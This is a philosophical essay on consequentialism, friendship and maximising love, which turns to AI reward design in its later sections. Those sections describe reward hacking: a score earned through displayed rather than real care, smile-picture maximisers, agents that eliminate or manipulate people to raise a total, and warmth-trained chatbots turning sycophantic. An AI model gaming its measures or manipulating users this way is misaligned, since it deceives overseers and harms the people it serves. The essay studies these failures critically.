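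Most people would think this a poor way to treat a friend. Some philosophers go further and argue that the goal is self-defeating, because people who try to maximise love become worse at loving.

### Promoting friendship and honouring it

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. People promote a value when they try to bring about as much of it as possible, in their own lives or anyone else's. They honour it when they act as it requires, even if acting otherwise would lead to more of it overall. A man who promotes honesty might tell one lie to stop ten other people from lying, while one who honours it would refuse. Clara would promote friendship by telling the secret and honour it by keeping quiet.

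Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, discusses T. M. Scanlon's view that someone who values friendship has reasons, above all, to be a good friend. She should be loyal, care about her friends' interests, stay in touch and spend time with them. She also has reasons to make new friends and perhaps to encourage friendships between other people, but these matter less when they conflict with being a good friend. If she betrayed a friend to make several new ones, or to give other people more friends, we wouldn't say this showed how much she valued friendship.

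Hurka replies that someone who only promotes values can agree with Scanlon about such cases. He thinks friendship is mainly caring about a friend's good. Because Clara and Ruth share a history, Ruth's good counts for more from Clara's point of view than a stranger's good, and their friendship counts for more than one between strangers. Caring about a good is worth less than the good itself, so Ruth's happiness matters more than anyone's friendly concern for it. If the friendship counts three times as much for Clara as one between strangers, she should keep Ruth's secret even before she considers how unhappy Ruth would be. Hurka accepts that this priority is not absolute, and the answer could change with enough newcomers at the table.

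This is a good defence of promoting values, but it gives up the goal of maximising the total amount of love in the world. Clara now wants as much love as possible with extra weight for her own friendships, and each newcomer wants the same with extra weight for theirs, so they no longer share a goal. If Clara goes back to counting every friendship equally, Scanlon's objection applies again.

### Motives and reasons

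Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that a good life needs harmony between what we value and what motivates us, and he calls a split between the two "schizophrenia". Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998) retells one of his examples. You thank a friend for visiting you in hospital, and she replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required her to come. She has done the right thing, but you may now wonder whether she likes you.

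The French translation of the article, *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008), gives the argument in full. The argument begins with an egoist who wants only her own pleasure. Love is a great source of pleasure, so she has good reason to want it. But to love a man she has to care about him for his own sake, and she can't do that while doing everything for her own pleasure. Even if they talk for hours, make love and go to the cinema, love will still be missing.

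Utilitarians have the same problem even if, like Moore, they count love as good in itself. If Clara spends time with Ruth because it produces something good, she could go skiing instead if that produced as much good. If she does it because it produces love, she could replace Ruth with anyone who produced as much love. And if she accepts only love between her and Ruth, she is no longer trying to maximise anything. Stocker adds that a person who simply aims at love overlooks the person she is supposed to love.

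Applied to the goal of maximising love, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone whose ultimate goal is as much love as possible acts from that goal.
2. Someone who acts towards a friend from that goal isn't acting for the friend's own sake.
3. Loving people involves acting for their own sake.
4. People with this goal therefore can't love anyone.

The argument applies to fewer actions than it may seem to. Stocker himself says that people can feed the sick well whatever their motives. If the woman with the £10,000 buys morphine to impress her neighbours, the patients' pain will still stop. But a father who flew his daughter over only to increase the total amount of love would not give her what she hoped for.

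### The husband who would change course

Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, denies that people with an ultimate goal must always be motivated by it. He compares two devoted husbands. John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows best what his wife Anne needs. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because he seems to look at their marriage from a distance. Juan says that he loves his wife Linda, that he even likes her, and that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him.

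Juan's friend asks him about the needier people he could help. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like his and Linda's, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who was in most need. He also thinks it isn't right to care only about one's own little circle.

Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan wants to lead the life that does the most good, but he doesn't decide everything by asking what would do the most good. He usually helps Linda because she is Linda, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares him with a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. When a coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself, the player comes to love it for its own sake and wins more often. His love of tennis is real, even though he would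 have given up the experiment if his game had got worse. Bieber argues that more than fifty years before the debate began, McTaggart, who advised people to decide by happiness, had outlined a theory that could meet the objection in this way.

Railton argues that we can care about someone for her own sake without putting her first in every conflict. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. On this view, Juan's love need not be only a means, even though he would change course if it did enough harm. Railton also points out that friends are not tools for producing friendship. A friendship with Ruth is itself an example of what Clara values, much as a happy afternoon is an example of happiness rather than a means to it.

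### When would he leave?

In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) think the problem lies in what they call governing conditions, rather than in motives, where Railton looked for it. They accept that Juan may have the right motives. Governing conditions are the terms on which a person enters, continues or ends a relationship, and they help to distinguish one kind of relationship from another.

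Cocking and Oakley add a premise that Railton's reply doesn't address: true friends don't make the friendship conditional on its doing the most good. A tutor and a friend may both spend evenings with a lonely teenager, enjoy it, and want him to do well. But if the tutor stops coming when the parents stop paying, he was never a friend, however fond he was of the boy. Similarly, if Juan would leave Linda as soon as leaving did slightly more good, he isn't a true husband, whatever his reasons for bringing her breakfast.

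Elinor Mason accepts something like this premise but denies that it applies to Juan. In *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998), she argues that a sensible consequentialist knows that being ready to end any friendship that falls slightly short of her goal would spoil all her friendships. If real friendships are worth having, she should be disposed to make friends and stay loyal to them. Her goal sets a condition on this disposition rather than on each friendship, so she would try to become less loyal if loyalty in general did more harm than good, but she doesn't ask whether she should still be friends with Ruth.

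Suppose that Clara's loyalty gives her ten friendships worth 20 units of love each. Two of them each take up time that she could use to create 25 units elsewhere, so dropping both would gain her 10 units. But if her readiness to drop people halved the value of the other eight friendships, she would lose 80. On these figures she should stay loyal to all ten friends.

*When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* raises a question that remains for both Railton and Mason: when should such a person stop relying on her loyalty and calculate the consequences? If she does so whenever the stakes look high, her friends may feel safe with her only when little is at stake. If she never does, it is hard to see what her goal still contributes to her friendships.

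### Badhwar's objection

Neera Badhwar, then publishing as Kapur, criticised the appeal to dispositions several years before Mason's article. In *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best* (Kapur 1991), she grants that a person might manage to be both a consequentialist and a devoted friend, but she thinks the two attitudes are *logically* incompatible.

When we love a friend as an end, nobody else can replace her. But a consistent consequentialist has to think that she places special value on her friend only as long as doing so promotes the overall good. Kapur thinks this makes the friend a means, whether the condition applies to the friendship or to the disposition behind it. So she rejects the step that Mason's reply depends on.

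Kapur's main example is a friendship between members of two hostile religious groups. It crosses a line that both groups consider sacred, and this causes tension and violence. If the harm is great enough, a consequentialist in the friendship has to end it. Kapur says the consequentialist can regret this as a personal loss but can't see any moral loss in it.

That seems too strong. If the goal is as much love as possible, the friendship is part of the total, and ending it is a loss even if peace allows more love elsewhere. Kapur's point about replacement is better. For someone who only counts love, a new and equally good friendship between two strangers would completely make up for the loss, but people who lose a friend don't usually feel that way.

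Kapur herself thinks friendship is moral in itself because being a good friend involves benevolence, justice, integrity and some independence of mind. The overall good can still outweigh it, so she might also end the friendship in the divided town. But she would have a moral reason to keep it that didn't depend on its effect on the total.

Kapur also argues that if nearly everyone is loyal, friendship as an institution is safe, and it may then do more good for a few people to be ready to sacrifice their friends. Someone who wanted to maximise love might therefore want a few people to love nobody fully. A matchmaker who gave up five close friendships and brought together fifty happy couples would have increased the amount of love in the world. This counts against the charge that the goal defeats itself, because one person can succeed by pursuing it directly and giving up her own friendships,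 even though it may be disastrous if everyone does the same.

### Whether love has to have favourites

A person can be irreplaceable without being a favourite. A mother may give both her sons equal weight and still not feel that a third child would make up for losing either of them. If love only required us to treat people as irreplaceable, someone could in principle love everyone without favouring anyone.

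Kapur thinks friendship also requires us to believe that the greater needs of others, or the needs of a greater number, don't by themselves outweigh the friend's value. She imagines someone leaving a drowning friend with the words "Sorry dear, there are more drowning on this end". The people at the other end are irreplaceable too, so the person leaving lacks partiality towards the friend.

Hurka explains partiality by shared history. Two people who read about each other in the newspaper and came to care more for each other's good than for anyone else's would not be friends, because they had never met. Friends care more about each other at least partly because of what they have done together. If Hurka is right, partiality is part of friendship and doesn't just tend to accompany it.

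Agape, as goodwill towards anyone, doesn't require this sort of partiality. The woman with the £10,000 has no history with the hospice patients, the people of the town or the father, so she can compare how much good she would do for each without betraying anyone. The conflict between loving and maximising is strongest for people who already have ties to someone they could help.

### The motives that do the most good

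According to Robert Adams's motive utilitarianism, a motive is good to the extent that it is useful. The wish to do the most good may not be a utilitarian's best motive, because people with other motives, such as devotion to a husband or wife, may do more good over their lives.

Railton gives the example of Juan and Linda, who work in different places and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he pays for an extra trip to see her. He knows that Oxfam could use the money to dig a well in a village suffering from drought, and that this would do more good, even counting Linda's low mood and his own guilt.

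Suppose the trip does 10 units of good, the well would do 50, and Juan faces this choice once a year. His devotion then results in 40 fewer units of good a year. But if he could become willing to send the cheque only by becoming colder and more self-centred, that change might lead him to do 60 fewer units of good in the rest of the year. On these figures, he should remain devoted to Linda.

Railton concludes that Juan does the wrong thing by visiting Linda, but does it from a character that he ought to have. He rejects Adams's suggestion that we have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. On Adams's view, Juan has done nothing wrong if the most useful conscience would allow a man to visit his depressed wife. Both philosophers can advise Juan to stay devoted to Linda. If he asks whether he should feel guilty on the train, Railton can tell him that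 a wrong act need not deserve blame, while Adams can tell him that the visit may not have been wrong.

The same reasoning applies to maximising love. Someone who wants more love in the world may create the most by wanting her husband's company, her children's happiness and a good gossip with Ruth, and seldom thinking about the total.

### Seeing people as individuals

In Meghan Sullivan's love ethic, love is a guide to how we treat people rather than a quantity to increase. According to Big Think's *Altruism*, Sullivan thinks that effective altruists may overlook how much it matters morally to see others as individuals. In her view, love should guide our care for people alive now and in the future.

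Giving by numbers could have this effect. A donor might learn from a spreadsheet that the hospice relieves 6 units of suffering per £1,000 and never think about any particular patient. One of the patients may prefer to stay in some pain on Thursday because his son is coming and morphine makes him drowsy. A loving donor would want the nurses to ask him about this, but a donor who only wanted a higher figure might not.

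An effective altruist can answer that the numbers stand for individuals. If the same donation would treat forty patients at one hospice and ten at another, a donor who ignores the difference and gives to the second leaves thirty more people in pain. An effective altruist can also give to a hospice that asks patients what they want.

*The Alienation Objection* describes a utilitarian reply called the "subsumption strategy", which holds that direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motives. On this account, wanting the least suffering can consist of wanting each particular patient to be free of pain. That seems a good answer for a donor choosing a hospice, but it is less helpful to a nurse, who has to find out what a patient hopes for from his last weeks.

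Love for future people is harder to understand in Sullivan's way. We don't know who will be alive in two hundred years, so we can't attend to what makes any of them different. We can remember that each of them will have a life of their own, but an effective altruist who counts them one by one already does that.

### Whether happiness faces the same charge

Maximising happiness faces much the same objection. Railton discusses the "paradox of hedonism", in which people who pursue only their own happiness may miss the commitments that make people happiest. His solution is also the same, since a person who wants to be happy can learn to care about her friends for their own sake. Being unselfish doesn't solve the problem for a utilitarian who aims at everyone's happiness, because a friend who said she was visiting you in hospital to increase total happiness would also sound cold.

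Maximising happiness can also require betrayal. If forty guests would each gain 1 unit of happiness from hearing Ruth's secret, and Ruth would suffer 30 units, Clara would raise H − S by telling it. A negative utilitarian would tell Clara to keep this secret, but to betray Ruth if that spared other people more suffering than it caused.

Even so, the charge is more serious for love. A woman who can't love her friends because she is always calculating loses some of the love she wants to maximise. A classical utilitarian in the same position loses only the happiness the friendships would have brought, and a negative utilitarian minds only the suffering their absence causes.

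The subsumption strategy also works better for happiness than for love. Wanting everyone to be happy means wanting something for each person, which is a large part of loving them. But someone can want the world to contain more love without wanting anything for anybody. If they want more love because they think loving and being loved are good for people, they can use the strategy too, but then their ultimate goal is people's good, and love is only one part of it.

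Stocker's objection is convincing against people who decide everything by their goal, whether the goal is love or happiness. Railton and Mason give them a way to keep the goal and still be good friends most of the time. Conee (2001) is more confident in *Friendship and consequentialism*. He thinks every argument that consequentialism conflicts with friendship fails, and that consequentialism encourages reasonable people to be "tremendously good friends".

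I think the case of Ruth's secret survives these replies. Clara may be so loyal that telling it never crosses her mind, and loyalty may be the best trait for her to have. But if the dinner would have produced more love overall, anyone who judges each act by the total has to say that she should have told it. This matters because, as Baker and Maguire explain in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, ideals such as friendship often involve behaviour that isn't consequentialist. If these ideals have real authority, they are counterexamples to consequentialism unless its defenders can explain that authority or explain it away.

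This objection counts against judging acts by an impartial total of anything, including love, but not against taking love as a guide, because a loving friend would keep the secret and find the newcomers something else to laugh about.

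## What happens when each goal is pursued without limit

Clara's loyalty to Ruth limits what she will do to increase the amount of love in the world, but an organisation or a machine may have no such loyalty. If its only task is to raise a total and it has enough money or power, it may keep going long after a sensible person would have stopped.

Pursuing a goal without limit can turn out badly in two ways. People may measure the goal poorly, so that the score goes up while nothing they care about improves, which can happen with any goal. Or they may measure it perfectly, but the goal itself may leave out something important, and then what goes wrong depends on the goal.

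### Real care and displayed care

Suppose a company runs a nursing home and wants its staff to care about the residents. It pays an inspector to score the home, but she can't tell real care, such as noticing that a resident has stopped eating, from displayed care, such as calling him "my darling", so her score is the sum of the two. The manager has a budget of 10. Real care costs 2 a unit and displayed care costs 1.

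| Spending | Real care | Displayed care | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on real care | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half on each | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| All on display | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A manager who wants the highest score spends the whole budget on display, because each time he moves 2 from care to display, he loses one point and gains two. Even with a budget of 1,000, he would buy 1,000 units of display and no care.

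The score may have been a good guide before anyone tried to raise it. Nurses who cared about the residents probably also spoke to them warmly, so warm words were a sign of care until the manager started paying for the words alone.

A better inspector would help. Suppose she distrusts display and gives each unit of it only q points. The manager then gets q points for each 1 he spends on display and half a point for each 1 he spends on care, so he buys care if q is below ½. This means she has to discount display by more than half. But if he finds recorded endearments that cost 0.25 a unit, she has to discount them by more than seven eighths. He will find cheaper displays as he gains time and skill.

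Each of the four goals has the same weakness:

| What the goal counts | Possible measure | Cheapest way to improve the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | Answers to a survey about mood | Coach people to give cheerful answers | Unhappy people who report being happy |
| Suffering | Pain scores that nurses write down | Ask fewer patients | Pain that nobody records |
| Love | Number of affectionate messages | Send them automatically | Messages that nobody means |
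| Compassion | Number of condolences | Offer ready-written ones to click on | Sympathy that nobody feels |

In an article on healthcare, Graves and Compson claim that compassionate AI makes the relief of suffering "explicit, rather than proxied". Aiming to relieve pain is better than aiming to fill beds, but a machine in a hospital can't feel the patients' pain, so it still has to rely on a proxy such as pain scores or facial expressions.

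A person who asks what a loving person would want done is not trying to raise a total, so she avoids the problem when making her own decisions. But if she trains nurses or machines to act lovingly, she needs some way to tell whether they have learnt to, and the easiest way to satisfy her may again be to show outward signs of love.

### When the measure is perfect

Now suppose the inspector can see into everyone's mind and always knows exactly how much happiness, suffering, love and compassion there is, so there is nothing to gain from outward displays. A very powerful agent uses the inspector's figures to pursue one goal and cares about nothing else.

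If the goal is happiness minus suffering, the agent looks for the way to produce the most pleasure from the resources it has. Suppose the resources that give one person 10 units of happiness a year could instead support 1,000 very simple minds, each with 1 unit of steady pleasure. Replacing the person raises the yearly total from 10 to 1,000, and this gain recurs every year, while any distress the replacement causes counts only once. The total is large because there are so many minds, whereas in McTaggart's oyster example it is large because one simple life lasts so long. The agent ends up filling the world with pleasure and replacing people who have plans and memories, because they use too much energy.

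An agent that minimises suffering could cure every illness and end every war, but people might fall ill or fight again. Removing everyone who could suffer is more reliable and probably easier. Even after that, the agent couldn't be certain that no suffering would ever arise. If there were a one in a million chance that new animals would evolve somewhere and suffer a trillion units, the expected suffering would still be a million units, so the agent would have a reason to keep searching for places where life might begin.

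If the goal is the most love, the agent creates as many loving beings as it can. It could design small, simple beings who love everyone they meet. Doubling their number would more than quadruple the total love, as in a village where everyone loves everyone else, whereas doubling the number of pleased minds only doubles the pleasure. Clara and Ruth each love only a few people, so they would be an inefficient use of space. If love requires a shared history, the agent has to give its beings time together. Each being would then take more resources, but the plan would stay the same.

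Compassion is worse, because it needs suffering to respond to. Suppose the agent can support 100 beings and decides which of them suffer and which look on. Each onlooker feels 1 unit of compassion for each sufferer, so with s sufferers the total is:

s × (100 − s)

Suppose an agent maximises the compassion felt among 100 people, counting one unit for each person's compassion for each sufferer. If only those who aren't suffering can feel compassion, the total is highest when 50 people suffer and 50 look on, which gives 2,500 units. If sufferers can also feel compassion for one another, the agent does best by making all 100 suffer, which gives 9,900. In both cases the agent must stop anyone from relieving the pain, because relief would lower the total. An agent that maximised compassionate dispositions instead would fill the world with kind beings who had no suffering to respond to, which is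 much less cruel.

A classical utilitarian can accept the world of simple minds, arguing that if only pleasure is good, a world full of it is the best possible, and that we dislike the idea because we are attached to creatures like ourselves. The worlds of love and compassion are harder to defend in this way because the agent's actions conflict with the attitudes it is multiplying. Someone who loved Ruth would not exchange her for a thousand affectionate strangers, and a compassionate onlooker would want the sufferers' pain to end. Maximising pleasure creates no such conflict, because pleasure doesn't involve a wish about anyone else.

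### Smiles as a sign of happiness

AI researchers have to think about both problems, because they often train a system by giving its behaviour a score, or reward, and adjusting the system to score higher. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building intelligent machines whose basic emotion would be unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use this recognition as the reward for more powerful machines.

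Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that a very powerful machine with this reward might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that intelligent would easily distinguish such pictures from people. Yudkowsky answered that it might distinguish them perfectly well and still make the pictures, if its reward favoured them.

Hibbard's reply would fix the measure if the reward itself responded only to real human happiness, but a machine could then keep everyone permanently delighted with drugs. A parent who loved her son would not want that life for him. Although Hibbard spoke of love, his machines would pursue people's happiness, so his plan has the same weakness as classical utilitarianism.

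### Love as help with growing

Lehman (2023) starts from that kind of worry in *Machine Love*. He wants machines to give people unconditional support in pursuing their own growth, which doesn't require the machines to feel love or pretend to. He draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill with four parts: caring about the other person, being able and willing to respond to them, respecting their autonomy, and knowing them more and more deeply.

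Lehman criticises software built on the assumption that whatever people choose is what they really want. On that assumption, a social media feed must be good for someone who scrolls through it for three hours. He argues that people can misunderstand their own needs, and that companies can design things that attract us strongly without satisfying us.

He illustrates this with a simulation called Maslow's Gridworld, after the psychologist Abraham Maslow. A simulated person moves around a grid looking for squares that meet five kinds of need, from shelter up to self-actualisation, and turns to a higher need only after meeting the lower ones. Each square has a *salience* (how strongly it attracts the person) and a *replenishment rate* (how quickly it meets the need). In the supportive version, squares with higher salience also have higher replenishment rates. In the adversarial version, Lehman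 adds belonging squares that attract the person more strongly but provide less belonging.

Suppose someone needs 10 units of belonging. An ordinary square provides 2 units a turn, so she leaves after five turns. If it provides only half a unit a turn, she stays for twenty. A designer who is scored on how long she stays therefore scores four times as high with the worse square.

Lehman refuses to reduce flourishing to a single number, which makes his kind of love hard to pursue without limit but also hard to train into an AI system. He hopes that language models have already learned enough psychology from huge amounts of text to recognise support for growth. But if designers use a model's judgements as a score, the system they are training may learn to earn high scores without supporting growth.

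### Kindness as someone else's reward

In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes defining kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward. Under this definition, a machine talking to a woman should choose the reply that gives her the highest expected reward when she takes her next turn.

The machine can't observe the other person's reward, so the method estimates it from the machine's own. It generates the reply that person would probably give, swaps the names in the conversation, and scores the reply as if it were the machine's. Hewson admits that this assumes other people want whatever the machine is trained to pursue, which will be far from the truth. The method also considers only one person, who might ask the machine for help being unkind to someone else.

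*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), also by Hewson, extends the definition to everyone the machine knows of, for all time. In simplified notation, the machine maximises the expected value of:

Σᵢ Σₖ γᵏ Rᵢ(k)

Here Rᵢ(k) is person i's reward k steps from now, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The paper reports no experiments and offers the formula as an example of an objective that people should agree on democratically.

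A machine can give someone what he wants by changing the world or by changing him. The formula allows both, although it looks generous because it counts what other people want rather than what the machine's owner wants. Suppose a man longs to make peace with his brother, which would be difficult to arrange. If the machine could persuade him to care about a simple computer game instead, he would get 1 extra unit of reward at every step from the next one on. With γ at 0.9, those units are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Under the formula, the machine should therefore change him as long as doing so reduces his reward now by less than 9 units.

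If the formula is corrected to judge the man's future by what he wants today, the machine should leave him alone, because today he would hate to forget his brother for a game. But this also rules out changes that people are later glad of. An addict may not yet want to lose his craving, and a child who hates practising may come to love the violin. A loving friend can usually tell these cases from the computer game, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

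Hewson acknowledges that a machine able to simulate people's thoughts could manipulate them, but considers the ability essential for empathy. Lehman's squares suggest that the danger exists even without that ability, because a product that attracts people more than it satisfies them can change what they want.

The formula also has the problems of other goals that maximise a total. A machine could increase the sum by creating people who are easy to please, or by ending the life of someone whose future rewards are likely to be negative.

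### Maternal instincts

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

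Hinton's proposal has an advantage over a plan to maximise love. A mother wants her baby to do well, but she doesn't want there to be as many mothers and babies as possible. So a machine that really resembled her would have no reason to create as many loving beings as it could.

Li's objection is still serious, because a mother decides what her baby eats and when he sleeps, and few adults would want a machine to do the same for them. VanderWeele's example of a mother who feeds her son sweets shows that sincere devotion isn't enough even with a child. Mothers also put their own children first, so designers would have to decide whom the machine should favour. And if they trained it by rewarding motherly behaviour, they would need to make sure it learned more than affectionate phrases like "my darling".

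### Training chatbots to sound warm

The best experimental evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. According to a 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, and trained the models on the results. The Indian Express' *'Warmer' AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* reports that the rewriting instructions asked for caring language while keeping exactly the same meaning and factual accuracy.

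The training's success was judged by how much more likely a piece of text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". This can show that a reply sounds like a friend's, but not that it is good advice.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions:

| Questions about | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
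| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average.

The gap was larger when users seemed vulnerable. Warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals when a user said she was sad, and 11 points more when a user mentioned a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a user who thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected him, but the warm one called the idea an intriguing piece of history and said many people believed it.

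Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues used the same conversations to train two of the models to sound cold, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models had become less likely to tell a sad person that she was wrong, but they hadn't become less capable in general. They did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, of broad knowledge.

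The study doesn't show what happens when a machine maximises warmth without limit. The researchers trained the models to imitate examples, and tested the versions that had gone through the examples twice, because further passes added little warmth. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. But the experiment does show that displaying warmth can do harm besides using up the money for care, as the manager's endearments did. The warm models became worse at something a caring adviser has to do, even though nobody had asked them to give up accuracy.

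People's opinions of a chatbot's empathy also depend on how researchers ask. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a study in which people rated empathetic replies from AI more highly than replies from humans, and the AI replies made them feel more heard and cared for. Yet when they could choose who would respond, they generally preferred a human. A designer who measured love by the ratings would replace the humans, but would mostly keep them if they measured it by people's choices.

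People's choices can also be a misleading guide to what is good for them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, report an experiment in which people used more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic ones ended up less satisfied with meeting people in person and more likely to return to the chatbot, so a company that measured success by return visits would judge the more sycophantic chatbots more successful.

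### Stopping at enough

One remedy is to set a target and stop when the score reaches it, which limits the damage a bad measure does but doesn't improve the measure. If the nursing home needs only 8 points, the manager buys 8 units of display and leaves the other 2 units of his budget unspent. The residents still get no care, but he wastes less money.

If the goal could be measured perfectly, a fixed target could prevent the most extreme results. If an agent has to produce a million units of happiness a year and 100,000 people already have 10 units each, it can leave them alone. But a target doesn't restrict the agent's methods, so an agent that has to halve the suffering of 100 equally unhappy people could kill 50 of them.

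Designers could also forbid particular methods, such as killing people, drugging them or changing what they want. These rules would exclude the worst plans described here, but designers can only forbid methods they think of in advance, and a powerful agent may find others.

### Pursuing several goals at once

An agent that wants happiness, friendship and knowledge may have less reason to sacrifice everything to one of them, depending on how it combines them into a score. Suppose a unit of happiness takes 1 unit of resources, a unit of friendship takes 2, and the agent has 12. If the score is the ordinary average of the amounts of happiness and friendship, the agent puts all its resources into happiness, for the same reason that the manager spends everything on display.

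The geometric mean of two goods is the square root of the product of their amounts, so the score is zero if either amount is zero.

| Plan | Happiness | Friendship | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only happiness | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Half the budget on each | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Only friendship | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

For this reason, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues describe, uses a geometric mean to combine the scores for models' answers in seven areas, including relationships, health and meaning, so that good scores in some areas don't hide a poor score in another.

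Ruan and colleagues propose their own measure of flourishing, which adds up six kinds of well-being with weights that sum to 1. A weighted sum alone would allow a large gain in one kind to make up for a disaster in another, so they add safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one kind of well-being or for any one group of people. They say the framework isn't ready to serve as a reward for AI systems, and that it needs democratic decisions about the weights and independent testing.

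Combining the goods for each person can give a different score from combining them for everyone together. If Ann has 9 units of happiness and 1 of friendship, and Ben has 1 of happiness and 9 of friendship, the averages are 5 and 5, and their geometric mean is 5. But the geometric mean for Ann alone is only 3, and Ben's is the same. A government that looked only at the national averages would miss that Ann is lonely and Ben is miserable.

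Combining goals does not stop people from measuring each one badly. If they measure friendship by the number of messages, the agent will spend half its budget on messages.

### Being unsure of the goal

An agent that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that we should build machines with this uncertainty, so that they learn what we want from our behaviour and let us correct them.

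Suppose a machine could replace a widower's visitors with a very affectionate chatbot. If this is what he really wants, the change is worth 10 units, and if not, it is worth −20. Asking him costs 1 unit, and for now assume that he knows the answer and tells the truth. Let p be the probability that he wants the chatbot. The expected values are:

- Go ahead without asking: 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20
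- Ask, and go ahead only if he says yes: 10p − 1

The machine should ask him before acting whenever p is below 95 per cent and there is a reasonable chance that he will say yes. If that chance is under 10 per cent, it should leave his visitors alone without asking him.

This helps with both problems, because the machine can be unsure whether affectionate messages measure love well and whether love is all that matters. But the protection disappears if the machine becomes certain too early. At 99 per cent confidence, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9. The widower may also not know what he wants, as Lehman warns, or the chatbot may have charmed him before he answers.

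### Asking the people affected

Requiring consent would block many of the worst plans. Most people would refuse to be replaced by pleased minds or to spend their lives suffering for an audience. The man who misses his brother would probably refuse to exchange him for a game. The agent has to ask the man before changing him, because afterwards he may be delighted with the game and agree to anything that lets him keep playing.

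Consent is less useful when an agent creates new people. A million small beings created to love can't consent to being created, and once they exist they may be glad they were. The agent could ask the people already alive whether they want to share the planet with them. But if everyone has to agree, one person could stop a vaccine, and if a majority is enough, fifty-one people could vote to make forty-nine others suffer.

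Some people can't consent. A nurse can't ask an unconscious patient whether he wants morphine, so she has to judge from what she knows of him and what his family tells her.

Consent also isn't part of any of the four totals. An agent that only wants to minimise suffering has a reason to ask permission if ignoring people would upset them, but it could avoid upsetting them by acting while they sleep. A consent requirement therefore has to be a separate limit on how the agent pursues its goal. A loving person doesn't need that rule in the same way. Ruth's friend would ask her before changing her life because she cares what Ruth wants.

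## The same decisions under each goal

Few people will ever choose a goal for a very powerful machine, but many decide where to give money, whether to have children and what to do about a cooling marriage. The goals can be compared on five decisions:

- A foundation can pay for pain relief for dying people, therapy for depression, cash for poor families or visits to lonely people.
- A couple can have a child who will probably be happy.
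- Someone asks whether the Earth would be better without sentient life, meaning beings that can feel.
- Rangers can treat wild deer for a painful parasite, with or without contraceptives to stop the herd growing.
- A pill would make a bored married couple more affectionate.

In the table, M marks a place in the ranking that rests on measured effects on well-being, and A marks an assumption.

| Goal | Charity budget, best first | Child (A) | Empty Earth (A) | Deer (A) | Pill (A) |
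|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | Depression (M) or pain relief (A), cash (M), visits (A) | Yes | Better only if suffering exceeds happiness | Treat, ideally with contraceptives | If the family would be happier |
| Least suffering | Pain relief, depression, cash, visits (all A) | No, unless it prevents more suffering elsewhere | Better | Treat only with contraceptives | If the marriage is painful |
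| What a loving person would want | Depression (M) or pain relief (A), cash (M), visits (A) | Free to choose | Worse | Treat, with contraceptives | If both want it |
| Most love | Visits first (A) | Yes | Worse | Treat, without contraceptives | Yes |
| What a compassionate person would want | Pain relief, depression, cash, visits (all A) | Free to choose, unless the child would suffer badly | Disputed | Treat, with contraceptives | If they are unhappy and both want it |
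| Most compassion felt | Visits first, pain relief last (A) | Yes | Worse | Leave them ill | No reason to |

### Dividing a charity budget

Researchers can compare very different charities by estimating how much each improves people's satisfaction with life. They measure this in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) bring together 24 such evaluations in *Giving to others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. Their own organisation, the Happier Lives Institute, produced 14 of them. *Pain Cause Exploration 3*, by Stewart, Dupret and colleagues (2026) at the same institute, gives a rough estimate for palliative care.

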